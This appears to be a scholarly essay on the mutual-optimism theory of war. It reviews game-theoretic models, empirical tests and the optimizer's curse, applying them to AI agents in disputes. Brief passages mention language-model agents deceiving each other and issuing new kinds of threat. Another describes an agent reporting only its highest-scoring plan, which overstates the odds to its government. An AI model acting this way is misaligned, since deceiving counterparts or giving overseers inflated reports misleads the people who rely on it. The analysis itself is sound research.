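Fey and Ramsay's other games drop the requirement that both sides agree to fight. Each country gets half the prize unless one of them attacks. In the first game, a country is equally likely to have poison gas, gas masks or neither. Gas gives a 90% chance of beating a country with neither but 30% against one with masks, and all other pairings are even. Before considering what the opponent will do, a country with gas or masks puts its chance of winning at 57%, and a country with neither puts it at 37%. If each side loses the equivalent of 5% of the prize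 by fighting, countries with gas or masks expect more from war than from half the prize.

In the only equilibrium, countries with gas attack and the others do not. A country with masks holds back because its decision matters only if its opponent won't attack. An opponent that won't attack has no gas, so the masks are useless and the odds are even. Two countries with masks therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic. However, a country with gas attacks a country with neither gas nor masks, which knows it would probably lose.

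Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that, in games of this kind, mutual optimism is never necessary for war. Any equilibrium without random choices that includes wars between two optimistic sides also includes wars in which at least one side is not optimistic. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are in, but either could have switched it on, so the presence of both doesn't explain it. Likewise, one optimistic type of country is enough to create some risk of war.

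But a cause can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still matter a great deal, as smoking is for lung cancer. The nine equally likely pairings in the gas example show a clear relationship:

| Countries that are optimistic | Pairings | Pairings that end in war |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 3 |
| One | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

In the same 2011 paper, Fey and Ramsay call mutual optimism and war "just coincidental", which is too strong for this example.

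Their second game supports their argument better. Two-thirds of countries are sound and one-third have a hidden vulnerability. A sound country has a 65% chance of winning against a vulnerable one, and all other pairings are even. If each side loses a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, every country prefers half the prize to war, based on its initial estimate of its chances. There is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, but there is also one in which every sound country attacks and eight in nine pairings end in war. If a sound country expects other sound countries to attack, holding back can preserve peace only with a vulnerable opponent, which it would rather fight.

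*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) presents the same games with a milder conclusion, that wars may start when both sides are optimistic, when one is, or when neither is. An AI agent's initial estimate of its chances is therefore not enough to explain an attack.

### What is still in dispute

Slantchev and Tarar agree with Fey and Ramsay that private information can lead rational opponents to war. Their disagreement is partly about the definition of "mutual optimism". Slantchev and Tarar use the term for beliefs that lead both sides to take risks, while Fey and Ramsay want a definition that does not refer to what the sides then do. The description of Slantchev and Tarar's model is also disputed. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) lists it among models in which one side can force the other to fight, but Slantchev and Tarar insist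 that war in it requires both sides to choose to fight.

Which model fits depends on the dispute. If either side can get reasonable terms by asking, the 2007 result is a good guide. If one side makes demands against a deadline, the risk-return trade-off fits better. If either side can strike without warning, the later games fit better.

*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* also describes a mistake that makes war look too attractive even to a side with accurate odds. Suppose two countries each have resources of 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the winner of a war takes everything, less 2 for the cost of fighting. A country with 100 has a 50% chance of beating an equal and a 90% chance of beating a country with nothing. Its average chance of winning is 70%, and the average prize is 148. The mistake is to multiply these averages, which gives 103.6 and makes war look better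 than keeping 100 in peace.

But the prize is large when the opponent is strong. Calculating each case separately gives an average of only 93.6, so the country should stay at peace. An AI planning system could make this mistake if one component estimated the chance of victory, another estimated the value of winning, and a third multiplied the two. Testing the first component's calibration would not reveal the mistake.

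### When better information makes war more likely

A perfect inspection would prevent war in the risk-return example by revealing B's strength to A. A would offer 0.5 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one, and either would accept. But an imperfect inspection, such as a test of B's strength that is right 80% of the time, can cause war.

| Chance that B is strong before the test | Risk of war with no test | Risk of war with the 80% test | Risk of war with a perfect test |
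|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

In the first row, the test stops A from gambling in most cases where B is strong. In the second row, A would have made the high offer without a test. When the test indicates that B is weak, A lowers its estimate of the chance that B is strong from 75% to 43% and gambles. A gains on average from having the test, so A has no reason to refuse it for the sake of peace.

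*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, September 2026) finds a similar reversal for a different kind of information. In its model, two parties escalate a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster destroys everything for both, and each is unsure how much it would gain by prevailing. The main result is that if the parties start out alike and both learn more about their own stakes, peace becomes more likely. In one example, where the gain could be anything from zero to ten times the payoff from conceding, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 29% when neither knows its stakes to 53% when both do. This happens because a party that learns it has little to gain concedes early, which ends the confrontation.

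If both parties are equally well informed, slightly improving one party's information also makes peace more likely, by about half as much as the same improvement for both. If one party already knows more than the other, improving only one party's information can make peace less likely. In Sorokin and Winter's example, one party knows its stakes exactly and the other knows only that its own are close to the average. Peace is then almost certain, because the less informed party gives way very early against most opponents. If that party becomes fully informed too, the chance of peace drops to 87%.

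This result suggests that a company could make a dispute more dangerous by giving its agent a better estimate of what the dispute is worth, even if the estimate is unbiased. It does not show that inspecting an opponent's forces is dangerous, because it concerns what each party would gain by winning, and neither party learns anything about its opponent.

### Secret knowledge and common knowledge

The effect of an inspection also depends on whether the other side knows about it. Suppose B now makes the single offer. B is weak, but A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is strong, so B bluffs by demanding 0.6. If A knows nothing more, it values war at 0.38 and accepts the remaining 0.4. But if A has secretly copied B's planning system and learned that B is weak, war is worth 0.7 to A, so it refuses.

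Both sides know B's true strength, but they fight anyway because B does not know that A knows. If B had known, it would have asked for 0.3, and A would have accepted. Instead B bluffs by asking for more, which is worth trying as long as B thinks the chance that A has found out is below 60%. An inspection that both sides watch removes the reason to bluff, while espionage can cause a war by exposing a bluff that would have worked. This is a practical worry with AI agents, because a thief can copy software without its owner noticing.

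### What AI agents could show one another

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects information failures to be especially likely between humans and AI systems, partly because people cannot easily interpret what happens inside the systems. Researchers who study agents that can read each other's programs are more hopeful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who act through programs can avoid mutual betrayal by submitting a program that cooperates only if the other player's code is identical to its own. If both submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) traces the idea to the economist Preston McAfee.

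DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt Slantchev and Tarar's example to show why being able to prove one's hidden strength may not be enough to prevent war. In their version, B has a weak point in one of two places, and A would lose by attacking the wrong one. Inspectors measuring B's strength would also learn where the weak point is. Suppose B would lose 0.05 if A attacked it. A strong B that admits the inspectors gets an offer of about 0.5 and then loses 0.05. If it keeps them out, it gets 0.5, whether by agreement or by war. So it keeps them out, and if A thinks B is probably weak, they fight.

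DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each agent commit to revealing its information only if the other agent's commitments guarantee how that other agent will respond. In the example, suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A's program could commit to giving B 0.55 if B is strong and 0.15 if B is weak, and to not exploiting the weak point. B's program reveals all of B's information if A's program has made those commitments, and otherwise reveals none.

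| | With the low offer | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong B | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Weak B | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A, on average | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Both sides gain because they share what the war would have destroyed. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could get while the others tried to punish it.

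The theorem shows what would be possible if agents could be fully transparent and make binding promises. According to the 2023 paper presenting it, existing systems had neither ability. People can read a short program's commitments in its code, but nobody can read a current language model's billions of numbers this way. B could also show A one model and deploy another. Even a perfect inspection of B's negotiating agent would reveal which terms it would accept, but perhaps not how well B's army fights.

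Agents that can read each other's code might still choose badly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any pair of fixed actions that is an equilibrium of the original game remains one when the players submit programs, however much of each other's code they can see. If two agents would each attack because they expected the other to attack, letting them read each other's code adds a peaceful alternative but does not remove the danger. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will also reject a differently written program that would have behaved identically, and they design programs that avoid this problem.

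Transparency can also help an aggressor. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that agents may be able to make new kinds of threat if they can simulate each other. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents that could see each other's code both cooperated and deceived each other.

### Capabilities that lose their value once revealed

Some strengths last only while they are secret. Suppose B is strong because it has found a flaw in the software that runs A's defences. If B proves its strength by showing A the flaw, A will repair it, and B's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 20%. A will then offer only 0.1. B does better by keeping the flaw secret, rejecting a low offer and fighting, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.5.

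In many markets, secrecy of this kind does not last. A company with good news discloses it, buyers assume that silent companies have worse news, and the best of the silent companies then has a reason to disclose too. This continues until every company except the worst has disclosed, a process economists call unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling can still happen when disclosure has moderate costs. It fails only if disclosing would leave some companies worse off than if buyers assumed the worst about them.

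Rivals on the verge of war can fail this test much more easily, because a strong side that stays silent can reject the worst terms and fight. In the risk-return example, a strong B gets 0.5 whether or not A knows its strength, so B will stay silent if disclosure would leave it even slightly worse off. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds more generally that when the classical conditions for unravelling do not hold, equilibria can range from full disclosure to none.

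A better deal would make a strong B more willing to disclose. If A agreed in advance to split the savings from peace equally, a strong B that proved its strength would get 0.6, and it would disclose if it lost less than 0.1 by doing so. The deal would make up for revealing the weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, but not for revealing the software flaw, which is worth 0.4 to B.

If B's strength depends on a flaw in A's defences, the two sides would need a test that confirms B's strength without revealing the flaw. A neutral inspector might let B's system attack a sealed copy of A's defences and report only whether the attack succeeded. But a report of success would tell A that a flaw exists, and A could delay the negotiations while it searched for it. Conditional disclosure would work only if A could commit to leaving the flaw unrepaired, or to giving B the same terms as if the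 flaw were still there. A government would find it hard to promise to leave its own defences broken, and even harder to prove that it had done so.

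## Statistical tests of mutual optimism in war onset and duration

No large data set records both sides' estimates of their chances before each crisis, including the crises that ended peacefully. Researchers instead measure conditions that ought to make the two sides disagree about who would win, such as a secret treaty or an even balance of forces.

Good substitutes are rare because states take visible facts into account. If everyone can see that A has twice as many tanks as B, both sides will adjust their demands, and the tanks alone should not cause a war. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that rationalist explanations therefore limit what anyone can know about when wars will begin. The error term is the part of a statistical model that its variables do not explain. But a model's failure to predict wars is not evidence for mutual optimism, because a model that left out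 any other important cause would also predict poorly.

Archives can help by revealing, decades later, something that one side knew at the time and the other did not.

### Strength hidden in secret alliances

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used this approach in a 2016 article. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent thinks, and researchers can estimate by how much once the treaty becomes public. Suppose states A and B each have forces of 100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces fighting, including allies.

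| Secret allies | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A has one with forces of 50 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| A has one with forces of 100 | 67% | 50% | 0.17 |
| A and B each have one with forces of 50 | 60% | 60% | 0.20 |

The true odds are even in both the first and last rows. A researcher who counted everyone's forces correctly but ignored who knew about them would see no reason for the last pair to fight more often than the first.

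Bas and Schub found that secret alliances were associated with a higher risk of conflict, as the theory predicts. The table suggests that such alliances would rarely be enough to cause a war by themselves. Even an ally half as strong as the state it supports creates a gap of only 0.1, which removes the bargaining range only if the combined costs of fighting are below 10% of the prize.

This can happen even if the opponent is not naive. If B knows that one in five states like A has a secret ally with forces of 50, it will put its own chance of winning at 48%. The gap is then 0.08 when A has the ally and −0.02 when it does not, so it averages zero over all crises. B is calibrated, but the crises with a secret ally are still more dangerous.

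This test captures private information but not psychological bias, because its measure is based on treaties and army sizes, not leaders' beliefs. If A's leaders overrate their own soldiers equally with and without a secret ally, the measure does not include their error. Bias could still contribute to the result because, as the political scientist David Lindsey points out, leaders with a secret advantage might overestimate its value. If A's leaders put their chance of winning at 75% when the ally really gives them 60%, the gap is 0.25, and more than half of it is error. Separating bias from private information would require checking whether states with secret allies won as often as their true strength justified.

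The main weakness is that states choose to have secret allies. A state might hide an alliance because it already plans to attack, in which case hostility causes both the secrecy and the war. *The logic of secret alliances* (2025) suggests a different motive. A public alliance may deter enemies, but it can also reveal which states share interests, and the members may prefer to hide that. States that want to hide shared interests may also be more likely to fight for other reasons.

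*Secrecy among Friends* finds that a state that has kept one alliance secret tends to keep its later ones secret too. This makes the problem look somewhat smaller, because secrecy carried over from an earlier alliance is weaker evidence of the state's plans for a particular opponent. But this tendency also means that secret alliances cluster in certain states, so there may be fewer independent cases than secret alliances.

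A 2004 study by Brian Lai similarly found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilised troops secretly. The objection about prior intentions is stronger here, since a government that has decided on a surprise attack has an obvious reason to mobilise in secret.

### Battles that both sides chose

Lindsey designed a test that doesn't require measuring beliefs or secrets. Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) reproduces his summary of it. In the age of sail, an admiral who expected to lose could usually sail away, giving up only empty sea. Governments rarely wanted their admirals to fight at a disadvantage, and English instructions from 1650 told commanders not to engage a more numerous enemy unless they saw some other advantage.

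Fleets could not always escape a battle, because the wind could favour either side. Sometimes both admirals chose to fight, and sometimes only one did, while the other was trapped, guarding a convoy, under orders to fight or unable to outrun his pursuer. Lindsey expected the number of guns on each side, which both admirals could roughly observe, to help predict who won when only one admiral had chosen to fight, but not when both had.

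Suppose A's ships and guns suggest a strength of 60 and B's suggest 40. Hidden factors such as the skill of the crews can raise or lower either figure by up to 30, with every value equally likely. Each admiral knows his own true strength. If battle and retreat cost nothing in themselves, Lindsey's model has each admiral fight when he is stronger than he expects the enemy to be:

- B fights only if its true strength is above 60. Fleets like B that fight therefore range from 60 to 70 and average 65.
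- A fights if its true strength is above 40. Fleets like A that fight range from 40 to 90 and also average 65.

A looks 50% stronger than B but has no advantage, on average, in battles that both choose to fight. If B is trapped, it has to fight whatever its strength, so its average strength is 40 and A should usually win.

In Lindsey's model, an admiral who chooses to fight may catch a weak enemy that is trying to escape. Choosing to fight raises the chance of a battle by the same amount whether the enemy is eager or fleeing, so an admiral can reasonably plan for the average enemy. Unlike the leaders in Fey and Ramsay's 2007 model, admirals do not have to lower their estimates when the enemy turns to fight.

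Lindsey coded 92 British battles between 1650 and 1833 in which each side had at least four ships. In the 58 one-sided battles, a share of the total guns that was 10 percentage points larger was associated with sinking or capturing about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's fleet. In the 34 mutual battles, the same advantage was associated with only about 1 percentage point more.

If gun counts were simply a poor measure of strength, they would also have failed to predict the one-sided battles. Lindsey's estimate for the mutual battles is imprecise. The standard errors imply a range of roughly −7 to +9 points, so guns clearly mattered less when both sides chose to fight, but they may still have mattered somewhat.

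Lindsey concludes that the admirals' optimism was mostly rational, partly because when only one side had chosen to fight, that side usually won, capturing or sinking about five more ships on average than it lost. Badly deluded admirals would not have done so well. But the contrast between mutual and one-sided battles could still appear if all the admirals shared a moderate bias. If every admiral in the example overrated his own fleet by 10, A would fight whenever its true strength was above 30 and B whenever its was above 50. Both would average 60 in mutual battles, and A would still usually beat B when B was trapped into fighting.

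Admirals may also have judged their chances better than heads of government do. They were professionals deciding whether to fight an enemy they could see, and they could be court-martialed for losing. Political leaders decide on war less often, can observe less of the enemy when they do, and sometimes risk less personally if they lose.

Researchers could repeat Lindsey's test with AI agents by giving each one visible forces and a hidden bonus or penalty, and letting either withdraw.

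### Uncertainty about relative power

Researchers can study many more wars if they use uncertainty as a substitute for mutual optimism. William Reed's 2003 study treated military parity as a sign of uncertainty. Reed reasoned that two evenly matched states can both believe they would win, while a lopsided balance leaves less room for disagreement. He found that conflict was more common when uncertainty, measured this way, was higher.

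But uncertainty is different from optimism. Two states that both put the odds at 50–50 are about as uncertain as they can be about who would win, but their optimism gap is zero. Two states that are each 90% sure of victory feel little uncertainty and have a gap of 0.8. Parity could also encourage war for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as when a state that was once much weaker has caught up and its rival fears what will come next.

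Scholars disagree about whether parity is associated with greater uncertainty. Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, argues that informational theories of bargaining imply that unequal adversaries should create more uncertainty than evenly matched ones. She analysed the language of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, formal assessments by US intelligence agencies, and found that analysts were at least as uncertain about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones. This gives Reed's measure some support, but it concerns how uncertain analysts felt, and Friedman's survey of officials suggests that such feelings are a poor guide to accuracy.

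In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) ask what makes assessments of military capabilities more or less valid, and note that earlier research gave little guidance. Without an answer, researchers who use parity or any other proxy for uncertainty are partly guessing.

Bas and Schub measured uncertainty differently from Reed and found the opposite result, that greater uncertainty went with less conflict. Their measure is based on the distribution of power among all the states in the world or a region, and so reflects how hard it is to predict the outcome of a war that others might join. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes two tests, one of whether a dispute began and one of how many began each year. Both controlled for distance, shared borders, type of government, existing rivalries and alliances.

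This can be reconciled with their finding about secret alliances. When neither side can foresee who will join a war, both have reason to be careful, but a secret ally makes one side more confident without making the other more cautious.

Uncertainty about one particular ally seems to have a different effect. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* examined rivalries from 1920 to 2001 and found that conflict became more likely after the leader of a third country came to depend on a different group of supporters at home, but only if that country was allied with only one of the rivals. The effect was strongest for non-democratic third countries. One rival may have hoped that the ally would now stay out, while the other still counted on its help. But the change may also have actually made the ally less reliable, so the rival who attacked may have been right.

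These tests are also harder to interpret because states partly choose how much they know. In a 2026 paper, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa observe that theories of war usually take differences in information as given, although states can spend resources to learn about their own capabilities, readiness and domestic costs of war. A state that expects a conflict has more reason to do so. If war follows and the state knew more about its own strength than its opponent did, the expectation of war may have caused that difference in information, rather than the difference causing the war.

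### Whether fighting brings beliefs together

If disagreement about strength causes a war, the war should end once fighting has settled the disagreement. A government can exaggerate its strength in negotiations more easily than it can fake the result of a battle. The loser of a battle is usually more surprised than the winner, so it should lower its demands by more than the winner raises its own.

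Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each expects a war to cost it 10. A puts its chance of winning at 70% and B puts its own at 60%, so they demand at least 60 and 50. These demands add up to more than 100, so they go to war. B then loses a major battle. If A's estimate rises to 75% and B's falls to 35%, and the remaining costs are also 10 each, they demand 65 and 25. Both can then accept a settlement, even though B still thinks it has a 35% chance of winning.

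Slantchev's *How initiators end their wars* (2004) tested several such predictions on 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991. He also used military parity as a proxy for uncertainty, and found that wars tended to last longer when uncertainty was greater. Information that emerged during the fighting mattered more than information available beforehand, and states that started wars tended to do worse the longer the wars lasted. Uncertainty may not explain the first result, because evenly matched armies take longer to defeat each other even if both sides know the exact odds.

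The political scientist Alex Weisiger identifies another problem with using parity to measure how much states disagree about who would win. If unequal pairs of states usually agree, the few that go to war are probably those that disagreed unusually strongly. Disagreement may then be as large in wars between unequal states as in wars between equal ones.

*Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) used data on when each participant's soldiers died to track the course of wars. Settlement became more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of more intense fighting did not make settlement more likely.

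Learning would produce most of these results, but other causes could too. After losing several battles, a government knows more about its chances, but its army is also weaker, so it might concede because the true odds have changed. Long fighting also uses up money and lives. Weisiger's finding about new leaders is harder to explain by losses alone. Leaders with no political ties to whoever began the war were more likely to take power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it once in power, especially in autocracies. The old and new leaders could see the same defeats. The old leaders may have been slower to accept what the defeats meant, or they may have understood but feared losing power if they admitted it.

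*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) proves that even when leaders reason perfectly, a limited number of noisy signals about strength can leave the risk of war higher than no signals at all, although enough of them eventually reduce it. An adapted version of the risk-return example shows how. In that example, A gambles on a low offer if it believes the chance that B is strong is below two-thirds. Suppose border clashes come first, and A has a 40% chance of winning each clash against a strong B and an 80% chance against a weak one. The table gives the risk that A's offer leads to war.

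| Chance that B is strong at the start | No clashes | One clash | Two clashes | Three clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32% | 18% |
| 75% | 0% | 30% | 12% | 5% |

In the second row, a single clash can mislead A, as an imperfect inspection can. If A wins the clash, its estimate of the probability that B is strong falls to 60%, and A gambles. Further clashes make that mistake less likely. In the first row, two clashes are more dangerous than one because one win and one defeat leave A's estimate at 60%, just low enough for it to gamble. A study that expected peace after every informative battle could therefore miss learning that had occurred.

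### Wars that outlast the disagreement

Weisiger doubts that mutual optimism can explain the most destructive of the wars that continue long after it is clear which side is stronger. If both sides expect a quick victory with few losses, they will find out within months that at least one of them was wrong. Sides that expect years of heavy losses would fight only if they disagreed much more about the outcome. He therefore expects wars that begin from mutual optimism to be either short or not very intense.

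He tested an alternative explanation on a data set of 103 interstate wars, half of which lasted no more than about four months. For each war he measured how much the balance of power had shifted in the preceding years, as a sign that one side might have feared further decline. His model predicts that after small shifts, half of wars end within two months and about 6% last more than a year. After large shifts, it predicts that the typical war lasts about half a year and more than a third last over a year. This pattern fits a commitment problem, which the two sides can't solve by learning the current odds.

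Without controls for other influences, such as terrain, shifts in power were still associated with more destructive wars, but the association was not statistically significant at conventional levels. The two sides could also disagree about how far a rapid shift had gone, so the measure may partly capture mutual optimism. When Weisiger excluded the wars that most resembled commitment problems, more intense fighting was associated with quicker settlement, as the learning explanation predicts.

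Beliefs can also fail to converge because the sides disagree about something that battles do not settle. *Slow to Learn* models uncertainty about how much one side wants to conquer the other, and finds that bargaining during the fighting may not fully resolve it. Repeated victories show that an army is strong, but not necessarily how much it wants to conquer. This might help explain Irajpanah's observation that wars between unequal opponents have grown longer over time, while wars between equal ones have not. When one side is plainly stronger, the remaining doubts are more likely to be about its aims and how long each side will keep fighting.

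### Private information or bias

The private-information version of the hypothesis has better statistical support, partly because secret treaties leave records that researchers can count, while biases usually do not. The naval battles are good evidence that commanders acted sensibly on private knowledge of their own strength, and the secret alliances are weaker evidence that states do something similar. Neither shows what share of wars private information causes.

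Evidence on bias is harder to interpret. Lindley and Schildkraut propose measuring miscalculation by how often the states that start wars lose them, assuming that states start wars intending to win. But calibrated attackers also lose some wars, and a state may attack without expecting to win, as Japan may have done in 1941. Losses can show bias only if researchers know what chance of winning the attacker gave itself.

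Schub's *Are You Certain?* comes closer to measuring beliefs directly. He collected more than 850 texts by individual speakers from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises involving the United States, and measured how certain the speakers were. He argues that overprecision is most common when governments exclude the officials responsible for diplomacy from their assessments, or when the leader has no combat experience. In those conditions, he finds that greater certainty is associated with war.

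This is the best quantitative support for the bias version, and it uses what officials said in private at the time. But it covers only the United States, and the American documents do not show what the other side expected. An official may also sound certain because he has excellent information, so certainty alone does not prove a mistake. Bias as a cause of mutual optimism therefore remains largely untested statistically. A good test would need both governments' estimates from the same crises, and enough crises to check those estimates against what happened.

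## How choosing among noisy estimates creates optimism about fighting

A government or an AI agent can judge its plans without bias and still be too optimistic about the one it chooses. Its forecasts depend on guesses about weather, morale and the enemy's response, so some plans look better than they are and others look worse. The plan that looks best therefore tends to be one it has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased.

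Suppose a planner compares three plans that each have a true 50% chance of success. The errors in its estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It might estimate the plans' chances at 43%, 49% and 58%. These average 50%, but the planner will choose the third plan and expect a 58% chance of success. Over many such decisions, the highest of the three estimates averages about 58.5%. If two opponents both choose this way, their average optimism gap is 0.17, even though the true odds are even.

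### Why the chosen plan disappoints

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. It assumes only that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that the errors would average zero if the planner repeated its analysis of a plan many times.

1. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is truly best. Otherwise the planner would have chosen the truly best plan.
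2. The chosen plan's true chance of success is no higher than that of the truly best plan.
3. The error in the chosen plan's estimate is therefore at least as large, in the upward direction, as the error in the truly best plan's estimate.
4. The error for the truly best plan averages zero, so the error for the chosen plan averages zero or more.

The average error is zero only if the planner always picks a truly best plan and a lucky estimate never decides the choice. The error is close to zero when the plans differ greatly in quality. If three plans have true chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 5.4 percentage points on average. With true chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, it picks the best one 92% of the time and the average error falls to 2.1 points. These figures use Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which replaced the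 original paper's much lower figures for the average error.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, the planner has no better candidate than the plan with the highest estimate. But if it compares that inflated estimate with a settlement, it may reject terms it should have accepted.

### Searching more plans

The error grows with the number of plans. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal value, in which the average overestimate of the chosen option is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The table extends the calculation to more plans. In it, the true odds are always even, the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and fighting costs the two sides a combined 20% of the prize.

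| Plans each side considers | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Average optimism gap | How often no settlement satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 8% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 0.17 | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.31 | 90% |
| 100 | 75% | 0.50 | Almost always |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.65 | Almost always |

A human staff might work out three plans in detail, while an AI agent could generate and score a thousand overnight. If the agent reports only the highest-scoring plan, its government might see an estimated 82% chance of success but not the 999 plans that scored lower. An agent that repeatedly takes the highest of its own noisy estimates during training can similarly learn to overestimate the value of its actions.

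The table overstates the danger of very large searches, because a thousand plans from one agent would share many assumptions. In Smith and Winkler's example, an analyst compares two equally good options and is equally likely to rate each one too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If the errors always match, the chosen option looks too good only half the time, so its estimate is right on average. In the planning example, if shared assumptions account for three-quarters of the variance in the errors, a thousand plans create about as much optimism as ten independent ones. The shared errors can still make every plan look too good at once, but are just as likely to make them all look too bad.

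Considering the enemy's options lowers the estimate. Suppose the planner tests each of its three plans against three possible enemy responses, all of which really leave the odds even. It rates each plan by the response that looks most damaging, then picks the plan with the highest rating. That response looks most damaging partly because of error, so each plan's rating is too low. The chosen plan's estimated chance of winning is about 48% on average, and two sides that both plan this way have a slightly negative optimism gap. An agent that searches hard for its own plans but barely considers the enemy's responses loses this protection against optimism.

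### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate of value somewhat sceptically and combine it with a prior, meaning what the planner would have expected before analysing that particular option. Suppose plans of a certain kind have an average true chance of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the analysis adds noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a plan's estimate is 75%, the planner should keep only part of the 25-point difference from the average:

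share kept = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.31

corrected estimate = 0.50 + 0.31 × (0.75 − 0.50) ≈ 0.58

Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the prior. If both sides had rated their best plans at 75%, the correction would reduce the optimism gap from 0.50 to 0.15. The two sides could then settle if fighting would cost them a combined 20% of the prize.

Shrinkage works because an unbiased estimate can still be miscalibrated. The analysis is unbiased because repeated analyses of any one plan would average its true chance of success. But plans rated at 75% are mostly average or fairly good plans that the analysis happened to overrate, and they succeed only 58% of the time. The corrected figure already allows for this, so choosing the plan with the highest corrected figure adds no further bias. Shrinkage would not have helped the strong states in the earlier example, because their estimates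 were already calibrated.

Shrinkage can also change which plan looks best. With the same prior, suppose a familiar plan is estimated at 62% with noise of 5 points, and an untested plan is estimated at 66% with noise of 15 points. Shrinkage lowers these to 60% and 55%, so the planner should prefer the familiar plan.

Comparing more plans is still useful when some are better than others, but it raises the uncorrected estimate much more than the quality of the chosen plan. With the same prior and 15 points of noise, comparing ten plans instead of three raises the chosen plan's true chance from about 55% to 59% on average, while its uncorrected estimate rises from 65% to 78%.

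### When the correction fails

A wrong prior can leave most of the optimism in place. An army that has fought only weak opponents might assume that its plans succeed 70% of the time. It would then lower an estimate of 75% only to 72%, and if its opponent did the same, the optimism gap would be 0.43.

Shrinkage can even create optimism about new kinds of attack. Suppose a planner has never used drone swarms and assumes they are about as promising as its usual attacks, whose true chance of success averages 50%. If a swarm attack really has a 30% chance and the planner's analysis estimates this correctly, shrinkage raises the estimate to 44%.

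The planner may also not know how noisy its analysis is. One way to find a prior is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of options to estimate their typical quality and how much they really differ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar paper published a year later. If the estimates of many plans have a standard deviation of 18 points and the noise is 15, the true chances must have a standard deviation of about 10. But a planner that thinks the noise is only 5 points will attribute nearly all the variation to real differences between plans, so it will correct an estimate of 75% only to 73%.

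An AI agent could measure some of the noise by analysing the same plan repeatedly. This would reveal errors that vary between runs, but not errors that appear in every run, such as a false belief about the range of the enemy's missiles.

Governments have few wars from which to learn how reliable their planners are, but even plentiful data can mislead. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 management papers that each used data to choose a better policy and reported how much it would improve results. Of these papers, 53 estimated the improvement with a model of what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 of those 53 had used exactly the same model to choose the policy.

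Bastani and colleagues then simulated assigning refugees to cities where no assignment could produce higher employment than a random one. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee matching had reported gains of 22–75%. Those gains might still be real, since the method can also be used where improvement is possible.

A fresh evaluation of the chosen plan would correct the optimism if its errors were independent of those in the first evaluation. Bastani and colleagues show that fitting a second model to separate data is not enough, even if both models are accurate and well calibrated on past cases. If the two models share a structural fault, the second can repeat the error that made the chosen policy look good. The fault can matter little in past cases but a great deal once the policy leads to unfamiliar situations. An AI planning system could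 therefore have a good record on ordinary operations and still overrate the unusual plan that ranked first in its search.

The safest way to evaluate a new policy is to use real outcomes. If past decisions were made at random, researchers can look at the cases where the decision happened to match what the policy recommends. A company could test its agents' tactics this way in small commercial disputes, but a government cannot start wars at random to find out which plans work.

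### The winner's curse

Selection can also occur among rivals who each make a single estimate. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described this in 1971 in auctions for drilling rights. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains that a tract of seabed may be worth about the same to every company, but the companies' experts disagree about how much oil it holds. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most and win, so it may lose money or make less than it expected. The engineers wrote that a company should be more worried about having outbid 50 rivals than two or three.

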